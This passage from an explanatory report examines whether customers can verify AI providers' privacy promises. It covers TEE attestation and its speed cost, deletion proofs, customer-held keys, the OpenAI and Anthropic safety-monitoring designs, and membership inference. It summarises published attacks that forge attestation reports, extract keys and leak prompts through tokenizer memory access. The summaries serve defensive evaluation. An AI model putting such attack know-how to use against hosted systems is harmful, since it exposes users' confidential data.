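Customers who want this protection for the most capable models have few options so far. OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers on 25 November 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*) and has given no date for general release. The service uses attested hardware, but how much a customer can conclude from the attestation will depend on what OpenAI lets outsiders read. For example, a customer would want to confirm from the code for Private Safety Processing that the only information it lets out is the category and severity of an alert, which it is designed to send to OpenAI.

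Google's Gemini reaches the public in this form mainly through consumer products. Apple's new Siri, for example, uses a custom Gemini model on NVIDIA GPUs (Stan, 2026, *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*), but that does not give a business attested access to the Gemini model of its choice. For Claude, Anthropic has published research on confidential inference, but this is a design paper, not a service customers can connect to.

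Cohere's business customers can now use its models through Model Vault. Companies also sell access to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and host. Phala, NEAR AI and Venice advertise TEEs, and Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* appears on the site of a company that offers the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3. Miller estimates that TEE-based providers handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that OpenRouter routes each day.

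### What it costs in speed

Measured slowdowns range from about 1% to nearly 40%, and much of the difference comes from software. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss of throughput, the amount of text produced per second, on NVIDIA's H100. The loss shrank as the server handled more prompts at once or longer prompts. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the newer H200, and its own attestation software did not slow the model further.

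*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports larger losses on a rented Google Cloud machine. Confidential computing reduced throughput by 15.0% and 17.5% for two models. The paper gives these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the slower, confidential throughput instead of normal throughput. The larger model also reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests. The paper suggests reserving 15–25% more capacity as a starting point for similar single-GPU systems.

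*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models on the same machine with confidential mode on and off. The GPU calculated just as fast either way, and the delay came from communication. Sending one instruction to the GPU took 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. In a test with about 181 instructions per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long. When the software recorded the whole step in advance and submitted it as one unit, confidential mode made the step only 4% longer.

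| Measured by | Set-up | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek | H100 | 4–8% less throughput |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Mistral-7B | 15% less throughput, 22% longer wait for the first word |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Qwen3-30B | 17% less throughput, 28% longer wait for the first word |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | 35–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, MiniMax-M2.7, tuned | About 1.5% |
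| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7, tuned | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training a model | 10–13% |

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells this kind of hosting and has an interest in low figures, but they also publish the high figures and the settings that produced them. Their tests leave out the time needed to start and attest a protected machine, which matters more if a provider often adds and removes servers.

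Encryption does not have to raise the price for customers. Kerner reports that, at launch, Cohere charged the same for the encrypted version of Model Vault as for the ordinary one.

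## What does a successful attestation leave unproved?

Even if every check in the hospital example passes, the hospital must still assume that the approved program does not log or export the notes, that the program matches the source code someone reviewed, that nobody has stolen the keys behind the signature, and that no copy of the notes took another route. If the hospital thinks each assumption is 95% likely to hold, and the assumptions are independent, the chance that all four hold is $0.95^4$, about 81%.

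### Trusting the approved program

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists several threats that NVIDIA does not cover, including payload logging, a malicious software image from the model provider, vulnerable code inside the protected machine, and a compromised administrator of the attestation system. The malicious image matters most here, because the model provider is the party the customer wants to check.

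Reviewing the source code helps, but it does not prove that the running software matches that code if the provider also controls the build and nobody else can reproduce it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that customers then cannot be sure the provider did not add a function that reveals their data. Even if the provider is honest, an intruder on the build machine could add such a function.

A valid attestation report can leave much unproved, as shown by the AI service Venice, which offers encrypted access to models through Phala's servers. Bednar audited this route in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* after writing a program that encrypts prompts for it. The gateway, the first protected server to receive a prompt, built its code at startup from a stored cache, so the measurement did not establish exactly what ran. Someone could have injected a key that gives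 full remote access to the gateway, and customers could not tell from the attestation whether anyone had. The settings also allowed public logs and allowed error messages that could contain fragments of failed requests. The measurements covered neither the software serving the model nor the model's weights. Bednar still thinks the attestation gives customers substantially more evidence than an ordinary promise not to log.

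Phala's reports also include labels that identify the gateway's source code. Phala warns that these are "not a trust root", because the running program supplies them itself. To make sure the gateway is running a reviewed release, a customer has to check that the hash of its configuration matches the measured value, and get the list of approved configurations from a source other than the gateway.

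### Prompts that take another route

An attestation covers one machine, but a prompt often passes through several. Phala's gateway, for example, has to decrypt each request before forwarding it, so the plaintext is visible both inside the gateway and on the server that runs the model. The customer therefore needs evidence about both machines. Phala documents the decryption and says that its receipts, which are signed records of each request, do not retain the request's content.

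For regulated data, Phala tells customers to confirm that the gateway verified the next server and that this verification was mandatory. If verification is not mandatory, a gateway can record that the check failed and send the prompt anyway. Bednar found that the gateway on Venice's route recorded the result but did not require a pass before sending the prompt.

Some designs decrypt even earlier. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an arrangement in which the customer's encryption ends at the cloud provider's ordinary servers, which then pass the prompt to the TEE. The cloud provider therefore has the unencrypted prompt before the TEE receives it, even if the TEE is flawless and its attestation is valid.

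Tools can also send data outside the attested program. If a model looks up a patient's symptoms with a web search, the search company receives the query, and the attestation covers only the program that sent it. A service might also switch to an unprotected server when its protected ones are full. The customer can guard against this by setting its own software to refuse any server that fails the checks, but it cannot control what happens beyond a gateway this way.

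On NVIDIA's B300 systems, the host runs the software that controls the connections between GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that customers can check whether those connections appear healthy, but cannot yet verify the control software or its routing tables through attestation. Encryption between the GPUs should limit what a dishonest host could learn by controlling this software.

### Physical attacks since 2025

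The signature on a report is trustworthy only if the provider cannot obtain the keys needed to sign a false one. Bednar argues that Intel would not risk its reputation by giving a small AI provider the means to sign false reports. Such collusion does seem unlikely, but a dishonest provider could instead extract the key from a processor it already owns.

The encrypted signals between the processor and the memory chips still cross the motherboard. Three attacks published in 2025 used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot, to watch or redirect those signals.

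Encrypted data can leak information to an observer because Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt memory deterministically. While the key $K$ stays the same, encrypting data $x$ at memory address $a$ always gives the same result, $E_K(a,x)$. An observer who cannot decrypt anything can still see when a value repeats at the same address, and if a calculation involving a secret uses only a few possible values, the repetitions can reveal the secret.

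In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used this weakness to extract an attestation key from an Intel server whose status was fully trusted and up to date. An attacker with such a key can sign a report containing the approved measurement $m$, the customer's fresh nonce $n$ and a hash of the attacker's public key. Every check then passes, and the customer encrypts the prompt with the attacker's key.

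The forged Intel report also undermined the GPU's protection. The team presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, then ran a chat interface for a language model without any TEE protection while still passing NVIDIA's check. That application used dstack, the component that several smaller private-inference companies share.

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the attack takes about three minutes and requires control of the operating system's kernel. That requirement would stop many outsiders, but a provider already controls the kernel on its own servers.

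Researchers at the same universities, Georgia Tech and Purdue, had earlier published WireTap, an attack that extracted an attestation key from Intel's older SGX technology with equipment costing less than $1,000. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that the newer TDX relies on SGX programs to sign its reports, so SGX matters to TDX customers too.

Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven, Birmingham and Durham, uses a $50 interposer to silently redirect protected memory addresses to locations the attacker controls. SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device* reports that the interposer can sit unnoticed until someone switches it on.

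| Attack | Products affected | Equipment | What failed | Chip makers' reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with DDR4 memory | $50 | Secrecy of SGX memory; SEV-SNP attestation | Out of scope; AMD planned no mitigation |
| WireTap, 2025 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation | Out of scope |
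| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5; all with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation; secrecy of a key inside an AMD protected machine | Out of scope; AMD planned no mitigation |
| SEV firmware attack, August 2026 | AMD EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 | AMD gives no figure | Control over the security processor that issues AMD's reports | Out of scope, but AMD supplied updates |

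The vendors do not dispute that the attacks work. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that its products do not cover this kind of attack. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and, on Battering RAM, in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025). AMD did issue fixes for the latest physical attack, according to its bulletin *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), though it still considers the threat out of scope.

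A researcher also said he had extracted an important SGX key from Intel's Gemini Lake platform. Intel (2026) replied in April that he had physical access to outdated systems with vulnerabilities it had already fixed. His claim is much weaker evidence against current servers than TEE.fail.

A software update cannot fix the underlying weakness. Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption through microcode, the low-level instructions it can update after selling a chip. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers resisted these attacks by varying the encryption on every write, but it supported only 512 MB of protected memory, compared with up to 1 TB for server versions. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix.

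### When the suspect holds the machine

For an ordinary cloud customer, a physical attack means someone gets past the guards and opens a server. The customer and the cloud company both want to prevent this, so Intel and AMD can reasonably leave physical security to the data centre.

When a customer checks an AI provider's promises, the attacker may be the provider itself or a host working for it. It has the building, the staff and as much time as it needs, and a company that buys AI servers can easily afford a $1,000 attack. Chuang and colleagues note that server TEEs depend on the operator for physical security, but many applications use them to avoid trusting the operator.

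The cost of equipment for watching memory traffic, which earlier work put at around $170,000, used to look like a barrier, but TEE.fail reduced it by a factor of more than 100. Attestation still makes dishonesty considerably harder. An administrator who could otherwise keep prompts by changing a setting has to tamper with hardware or exploit a security flaw, which nobody does by accident and which would be difficult to explain if a colleague reported it. Attestation therefore remains good protection against a careless provider and most remote intruders.

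### Attacks through the host's software

A malicious host can sometimes recover prompts without opening the server. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) did this on protected Intel machines using only the host's software. Before a language model processes a prompt, a tokenizer looks up each word or word fragment in a table. The host cannot read the table's encrypted contents, but it can observe which parts of memory the tokenizer accesses. Because the lookup procedure is public, the host can work out the words from the pattern of accesses.

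*OTRO* (2026), a paper on defending the tokenizer, reports that the recovered prompts were more than 90% similar to the originals across different model families. GPU protection does not help, since the leak happens on the main processor before the model starts running. All three generations of Intel processors tested were vulnerable.

In this attack, the attestation truthfully shows that the approved program is running on a genuine processor, yet the prompt still leaks. Hornetz and colleagues notified Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025. *TDXRay* (2026) includes Intel's reply that developers can prevent the attack in software by following Intel's guidance. The team also built a tokenizer whose memory accesses look the same whatever the prompt, and found the slowdown acceptable. Someone reviewing a private-inference service should check whether its tokenizer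 has this protection.

AMD's technology also had several failures in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that Fabricked, an attack from ETH Zurich, lets a malicious host read protected memory and forge attestation reports with a 100% success rate. AMD treats it as a threat to integrity and rates its severity 5.9 out of 10. AMD had released fixes for its main server processors by mid-December 2025, four months before it published *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026).

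*Staleus* (2026) describes another way for a host to read and change data inside a protected AMD machine that passes attestation. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* traces what appears to be the same problem to a system setting that the host controls. StackWarp can give an attacker complete control of a protected machine on AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. CISPA, the German research centre that found it, says such control requires hyperthreading, which lets two tasks share a processor core. A fourth attack, PowerHooK, infers secrets from power readings. AMD regards it as a new way to exploit known vulnerabilities.

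Attestation can help after such discoveries, because the report includes the firmware version, so the customer's software can refuse old versions. For Fabricked, AMD published the minimum version numbers to accept. But Shen and Qin (2026) broke this safeguard on AMD's EPYC Milan processors in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*.

AMD had designed the safeguard around a chain of hashes. Each chip contains a secret root seed, which can be written $k_{255}$, and the chip computes the rest of the chain as

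$$k_{v-1} = H(k_v).$$

In simplified form, firmware version $v$ receives only $k_v$ and uses it to derive its signing key. An attacker who breaks old firmware can compute the secrets for even older versions, but cannot reverse the hash to get those for newer ones. Shen and Qin extracted the root seed using only software. With it, they could forge reports for any version, including ones AMD has not yet released.

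A customer gains nothing by insisting on new firmware if the host has done this to its chip. AMD was told about the two parts of the attack in January and April 2026. The demonstration covered only Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, so a cautious customer could accept reports only from newer processors.

### Would knowing the machine's location help?

An ordinary attestation identifies the software but not the machine's location. A provider could claim to use a guarded data centre while running a compromised server in its own office. Rezabek and colleagues propose closing this gap by linking the TEE's report to a second signature, made with a security chip that the cloud company certifies. They treat the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party", arguing that the damage to its reputation from attacking customers would outweigh any gain.

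In Sakurai's simpler scheme, the organisation that manages a server signs the processor's unique number, and the customer's software compares this number with the one in the attestation. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in tests, while a signature from the security chip in the other design took 300 to 550 milliseconds. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD offers cloud companies a signing key that identifies them.

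These schemes protect well against a key stolen from a machine outside the data centre, because a report signed with it carries the wrong processor number. They protect much less against a provider that owns the data centre. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, and a provider that certifies its own servers proves only that it has them.

Independent hosting makes location proofs more useful. For example, Apple controls the software on its servers in Google's cloud, but Google has physical custody, so Apple would need Google's help to tamper with the hardware. However, a host can carry out the TDXRay attack without the software owner's help. Independent hosting also doesn't prevent the possible sources of a Battering RAM attack that SecurityWeek lists, which include rogue employees, technicians, law enforcement, and tampering during manufacture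 or shipping.

Tamper detection could catch some of these attacks. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a public registry of processors and their locations. Its members inspect machines in person, use tamper-evident radio tags and vote before adding an entry. Sakurai criticises this as costly, but for a customer who distrusts the provider, inspection by an outsider is the most valuable part. An inspection still shows only the machine's condition on that day, and a seal would not reveal a memory module that someone altered before delivery. Software is a poor substitute for physical checks, since the operating system cannot detect Battering RAM's interposer. It is more likely to detect TDXRay, which causes an unusual number of memory faults that a monitor inside the protected machine can count.

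Faster revocation limits the damage after someone discovers a stolen key. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes a recovery process in which all relevant parties must install updates before customers can rely on attestation to tell which machines have been repaired. Under Sakurai's scheme, the organisation can withdraw its endorsement of a server immediately, without waiting for the chip maker.

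Suppose a hospital sends 2,000 prompts a day and a stolen key goes unnoticed for 60 days. The thief can read up to 120,000 prompts, plus another 14,000 if revocation then takes a week. Fast detection therefore matters far more than fast revocation, but a provider that stole the key itself has no reason to report the theft.

### The four promises

The table assumes that an independent reviewer has read the approved code and matched it to the measurement.

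| Promise | What a valid attestation shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The provider stores nothing | The program that handled the prompt does not save it | Copies made by gateways, tools, backup routes or a compromised host |
| No employee can read the content | Administrators cannot read the prompt through normal controls | Physical attacks, side channels and remote access that the measurement misses |
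| No model trains on it | Only indirect evidence: the attested program does not pass the prompt to a training set | Training on copies from elsewhere, including training the provider does not disclose |
| The provider deletes it on request | Nothing about copies stored outside the TEE | Saved files, logs, backups and models already trained on the data |

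## Can a provider prove that it erased a stored copy?

A provider can answer a customer's request to delete a file with a confirmation, a log entry or a signed certificate. None of these proves that the file is gone, because the provider could have copied it first without changing the original.

Suppose an honest provider erases the file and then answers every question the customer asks. A dishonest provider can copy the file to a disk in another building, erase the original with the same software, and give the same answers. The customer sees the same messages in both cases, so for any test

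$$\Pr[\text{pass} \mid \text{erased}] = \Pr[\text{pass} \mid \text{copied, then erased}].$$

This argument assumes that the provider has somewhere to put the copy and that the data can physically be copied. Cryptographers have found ways to prove deletion when one of these assumptions fails.

### A device with no room for a copy

*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes a way to clear malicious software from small devices, such as sensors, before installing new code. The verifier sends $n$ random bits to a device with $n$ bits of writable memory and, once they have all arrived, asks for them back. Random data can't be compressed, so the device has to overwrite everything it held to store them. In a version that sends less data back, the device returns only a short checksum. The verifier sends the key for the checksum at the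 end of the stream, so the device can't compute the checksum early and discard the data.

If the device keeps $s$ bits of old data, it has room for only $n-s$ of the new bits and must guess the other $s$. It succeeds with probability at most $2^{-s}$, which is about $3 \times 10^{-39}$ for a 128-bit secret.

The verifier has to know exactly how much memory the device has, and the device must not be able to store data elsewhere or use another machine during the test. For confidential data, the verifier also has to know that no copy left the device before the test.

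A commercial data centre meets none of these conditions. Its servers are networked, and the provider can add disks without telling anyone. The test would also take about two and a half years to fill one exabyte of storage (a billion gigabytes) over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, and it would wipe every other customer's files.

### Data that nobody can copy

In *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion*, Broadbent and Islam (2020) use the fact that quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum state. Their scheme stores an encrypted message using qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. A sender can write a bit into a qubit in either of two ways, called bases. Measuring the qubit in the same basis returns the bit, but measuring it in the other gives a random result and destroys the original bit.

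The customer writes random bits into a row of qubits and keeps the basis used for each one secret. The bits written in one basis help encrypt the message, and those written in the other serve as checks. To prove deletion, the provider measures every qubit in the check basis, which destroys the bits needed for decryption, and sends back the results. The customer compares these results with the check bits.

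If the provider had instead measured everything in the encryption basis to read the message later, it would get each check bit right only half the time. With $k$ check bits, it would pass with probability $2^{-k}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-31}$ for $k = 100$. After a valid proof, the message stays unreadable even if the provider later obtains the key.

But the proof covers only a message that the provider stored without decrypting. An AI provider has to decrypt a prompt to answer it, which gives it ordinary text that it can copy. The scheme would also need a way to send qubits to the provider and keep them intact for as long as the provider stored the data, whereas commercial data centres keep prompts on ordinary disks and memory chips.

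### Destroying a key instead of a file

A more practical approach is for the provider to store only encrypted data while the customer controls the key. The customer can then make every stored copy unreadable by destroying the key, without knowing where the copies are.

OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ* describes a system of this kind, called enterprise key management. The customer creates a master key $K$ in a key service of their choice, and OpenAI never sees it. OpenAI encrypts the customer's data $x$ with its own data key $d$, then has the key service encrypt $d$:

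$$c = E_d(x), \qquad w = E_K(d).$$

OpenAI stores $c$ and $w$ together. To read the data, it sends $w$ to the key service, gets $d$ back and decrypts $c$. If the customer revokes $K$, the key service stops returning $d$, and $c$ becomes useless even in backups the customer never knew about. OpenAI keeps data keys in memory to save time, so revocation typically takes up to an hour. Revocation is also irreversible, and if a customer loses the master key, OpenAI can't recover the data.

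The weak point is $d$, which OpenAI generates and handles unencrypted. OpenAI says it never writes these keys to storage unencrypted, but a customer can't check that any more easily than they could check a deletion. If OpenAI used a new 32-byte key every hour, secretly saving a year's worth would take only about 280 kilobytes.

OpenAI recommends that customers test revocation in a trial workspace. The test can show that the normal service stops working without $K$, but not that nobody saved $d$. The key service's log can't show this either, because OpenAI can decrypt many messages with a data key it already has in memory.

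Customer-held keys therefore protect well against forgotten backups and against theft of the stored files after the customer has revoked the key, but poorly against a provider that deliberately kept a readable copy while it had access.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic now offer

Both companies want to monitor their strongest models for attacks spread over many requests, so someone has to store the conversations. Each company now has a way to let the customer store them.

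OpenAI's documentation lists two forms of Private Safety Processing. In the first, customers with zero data retention (ZDR) must set up storage that they control, and OpenAI's automated systems analyse the conversations kept there. In the second, Private Retention, OpenAI keeps content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and its staff may review it only if the law requires. OpenAI can require a ZDR customer to use Private Retention for a particular model.

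In August OpenAI said that customers would control the keys to any content it stored for this purpose, and that its staff would have no copy. The current documentation says that the Private Retention logs are encrypted but doesn't say who holds the keys. It refers readers to an appendix of OpenAI's technical white paper, which the company had promised for September. Customers can make the logs unreadable only if they control the keys.

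Anthropic opened its equivalent, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), as a public beta on 23 November, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (2026). Automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic has not disclosed the length of the window.

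*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) says that when the system finds something, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer without including any prompts or responses. The customer's security team reads the relevant transcripts in its own storage and reports back to Anthropic.

| Arrangement | Who stores the conversations | Who controls the keys | What the AI company's staff receive |
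|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ZDR with Private Safety Processing | The customer | The customer | The category and severity of an alert |
| OpenAI: Private Retention | OpenAI | The customer, according to the August announcement | The same, plus content if the law requires human review |
| Anthropic: standard terms for its strongest models | Anthropic, normally for 30 days | Anthropic, unless an eligible customer adds their own keys | Flagged content, through a logged process |
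| Anthropic: EFS | The customer, if they choose this option | The customer, if they choose this option | The customer's report on a case |

Under the standard terms, Anthropic may keep flagged data for longer than 30 days. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a limit of two years. It also reports that EFS still requires 30 days of storage, but the customer stores the data. The customer pays for the storage and has to staff the alert queue.

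Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options in EFS. If a bank's clients learn only that it uses EFS, they still don't know which of these protections it has switched on.

On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, Amazon operates the safeguards and keeps the data in its own environment, away from Anthropic. The customer has to trust Amazon instead. If the customer also keeps their encryption key with Amazon, they depend on it for the storage, the key and the monitoring.

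### The provider's software still reads the text

Neither design stops the provider's software from reading the conversation. The model must process the unencrypted prompt, and the monitoring system reads the text when it scans stored conversations. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that hiding data from a company's employees is different from hiding it from the company's systems. It found in early September that neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

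According to Pogorelec, Anthropic says neither it nor its cloud partners keep copies after transferring a conversation to the customer's storage. The customer has no proof of this, for the same reason they have no proof of any other deletion. The customer's audit logs can record when the monitoring system opens a stored file, and an unexplained access would be worth investigating. But the logs can't show what the system did with the text, or whether a copy made before the transfer still exists.

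Attestation could narrow this gap. The customer's key service could release a key only to a program with an approved measurement, so an altered monitoring program could not open the files. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that encryption and attestation can give stronger guarantees than policy alone, but lists software updates and appeals among the unsolved difficulties. Even with attestation, the text is readable inside the protected machine, so the physical and side-channel attacks on TEEs remain a risk.

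### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption would let a provider run a model on a prompt it can't read. The customer sends an encrypted prompt, the provider computes on it without decrypting it, and only the customer can decrypt the answer. The provider could keep everything it received but still couldn't read it.

A toy example shows the idea. A customer who wants to add 5 and 7 without revealing them adds secret random numbers, 40 and 23, and sends 45 and 30. The provider returns the sum, 75. The customer subtracts 63 and gets 12. Fully homomorphic schemes also support multiplication. If $E$ encrypts and $D$ decrypts, then

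$$D\big(E(a) \oplus E(b)\big) = a+b, \qquad D\big(E(a) \otimes E(b)\big) = a \times b,$$

where $\oplus$ and $\otimes$ are operations that the provider can carry out without the key. Addition and multiplication are enough to approximate the calculations in a language model.

The main obstacle is speed. These schemes hide each value by adding a small random error, which grows with every operation, especially multiplication. The provider has to run a slow procedure called bootstrapping to reduce the error before it makes the value unrecoverable. Encrypted values also take up much more memory than the originals, and a large model carries out billions of multiplications for each token it produces. Commercial private-inference services therefore use TEEs instead.

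Faster schemes would still conflict with safety monitoring. A provider could run its misuse detector on the encrypted text, but the result would also be encrypted with the customer's key. The provider would have to rely on the customer to reveal an alert, even if the customer was misusing the model.

### Running the model on one's own machines

A customer who runs an open-weight model on their own servers does not have to send the developer any prompts. They can block outgoing connections to stop the software from leaking data, and destroy the disks when they no longer need them.

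This option costs money and takes staff time. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that running open models takes more technical expertise and can mean giving up the best performance in areas such as coding and financial analysis. A small office computer can run some small models but not the most advanced ones. Rob Gregory, chief information security officer at the cybersecurity company Optiv, described the choice as "trading control for responsibility".

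Some organizations already limit their use of AI to protect their data. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* relays a September 2026 report by The Information that some large customers limit which models employees can use, and for which tasks, because they fear that AI companies will train on their intellectual property. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because Anthropic's retention rule would have exposed its private questions.

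The chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir have also warned businesses about handing their knowledge to AI labs, though both companies sell AI products of their own. These reports are good evidence that customers are worried, but not that OpenAI or Anthropic broke a promise.

Customers can now also use Claude, a leading proprietary model, inside their own data centres through AWS AI Factories, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026). This could reduce the loss of capability that comes with self-hosting. How much privacy it adds depends on who administers the machines and whether the customer can disconnect them from outside networks.

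## Can a model's answers show that it was trained on your data?

Customers can't search a provider's training data, but they can test its models using membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given item was in the training data. The tester gives the model a text, such as an unpublished proof, and checks whether the model's loss, or prediction error, is unusually low. Training on a single document usually changes the loss on that document too little to settle a dispute.

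### From a loss threshold to a likelihood ratio

The simplest test computes the loss $\ell(f,x)$ of model $f$ on text $x$ and reports that the provider used the text if

$$\ell(f,x) < \tau$$

for some threshold $\tau$. But a standard software licence gets a low loss from almost any model, and a list of phone numbers may get a high loss even from a model that trained on it. The threshold therefore mostly separates easy texts from hard ones. A popular variant, Min-K%, looks only at the tokens the model found least likely, which reduces the problem without removing it.

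It helps more to compare the suspect model with a reference model, a similar model that never trained on the text. If both models predict the text well, the text is probably just easy to predict, but if only the suspect model does, training is a better explanation.

The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, extends this idea to many reference models, some trained with the text and some without it. (Researchers call these tests "attacks" because they can expose private data.) It compares how well each group explains the suspect model's loss:

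$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p\big(\ell(f,x) \mid \text{trained with } x\big)}{p\big(\ell(f,x) \mid \text{trained without } x\big)}.$$

Suppose losses on a draft are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, and average 2.7 for models that trained on it and 2.8 for models that did not. If the suspect model's loss is 2.65, that loss is about 2.7 times as likely if the provider trained on the draft than if it did not, so $\Lambda \approx 2.7$.

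To work out how often such a test goes wrong, someone has to say exactly what "not trained on" means. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, imagine a provider that has collected a dataset $D$ containing $x$ and tosses a coin to decide whether to remove $x$ before training. The null hypothesis, $H_0$, is that the provider removed it. If the test reports use whenever a statistic $T(f,x)$ falls in a region $S$, its true and false positive rates are

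$$\text{TPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D)}\big[T(f,x) \in S\big], \qquad \text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D \setminus \{x\})}\big[T(f,x) \in S\big].$$

Both probabilities are defined over repeated training runs, which produce slightly different models because training involves random choices, such as the order of the data. The false positive rate is the fraction of runs without the draft in which the test would flag the model as trained on it.

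Many experiments also report the AUC, the probability that a test gives a randomly chosen training item a higher score than a randomly chosen item from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

### Benchmarks that measured dates

Early results on language models looked promising. The WikiMIA benchmark treated Wikipedia text from before 2023 as training data and newer text as text outside the training set, and Min-K% achieved an AUC of about 0.7 on it.

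In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on Pythia, a family of models with public training data. When they compared training and held-out Wikipedia text from the same period, the AUC fell to about 0.5. They then repeated the WikiMIA comparison, but replaced the older articles with text that Pythia had never trained on. The AUC was again about 0.7, which showed that Min-K% had been detecting the age of the articles.

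Other benchmarks had the same flaw. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tried to separate training items from outside items without using the model, which should be impossible on a fair benchmark. On several published benchmarks, their method beat the best reported attacks. Dates and small differences in how researchers had collected the two sets helped distinguish them. Even when two sets match on average, unusual items can reveal which set they belong to.

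### When researchers control the training

The poor results on fair benchmarks could mean either that the tests were too weak or that the models retained too little. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) addressed this question by training more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random halves of a large web dataset. They ran LiRA with 128 reference models per test, far more than an outsider could afford to train for a commercial model.

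LiRA clearly beat guessing, but not by much. When each model went through its training data once, as is common in large runs, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Repetition made detection easier, and one model's AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797 after ten passes through the data. Of the 1,000 items that LiRA flagged most confidently in another model, 713 were training items. For many individual items, a different random seed could reverse the verdict.

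Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came closer to the ideal experiment. They repeated a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one document from each pair to add to the training data. The institute's model was trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the replaced passages, so it served as an almost perfect reference.

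Even so, the basic comparison gave an AUC of 0.767 for documents the model was trained on once. At a 1% false positive rate, it detected only 3.8% of them, and a refined version detected 8.8%. Tests without a reference model detected at most 1.6%.

Some types of document were much easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each source, the basic comparison caught 52% of posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, but only 5.5% of scientific papers. A mathematician's drafts are probably more like the papers. Repetition again helped. The detection rate for papers rose from 6% for one copy to 41% for four and 79% for eight, though each figure is based on only about 100 pairs.

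Later training weakens the signal without removing it. Documents added early in the stage had at most 21% of their initial effect left by the end. But when the team then turned the model into a chatbot, using the institute's own training recipe, 89% of the average effect remained.

In the same experiment, training on some scientific papers also lowered the model's loss on other papers it had never seen, and this drop was nearly twice as large as the effect of training on a particular paper. A provider that trained only on other documents from a customer's field could therefore be falsely accused of training on the customer's files.

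### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Customer conversations would most naturally be used after a model's main training, in fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen dataset, often in several passes, so each item can leave a stronger trace in the model.

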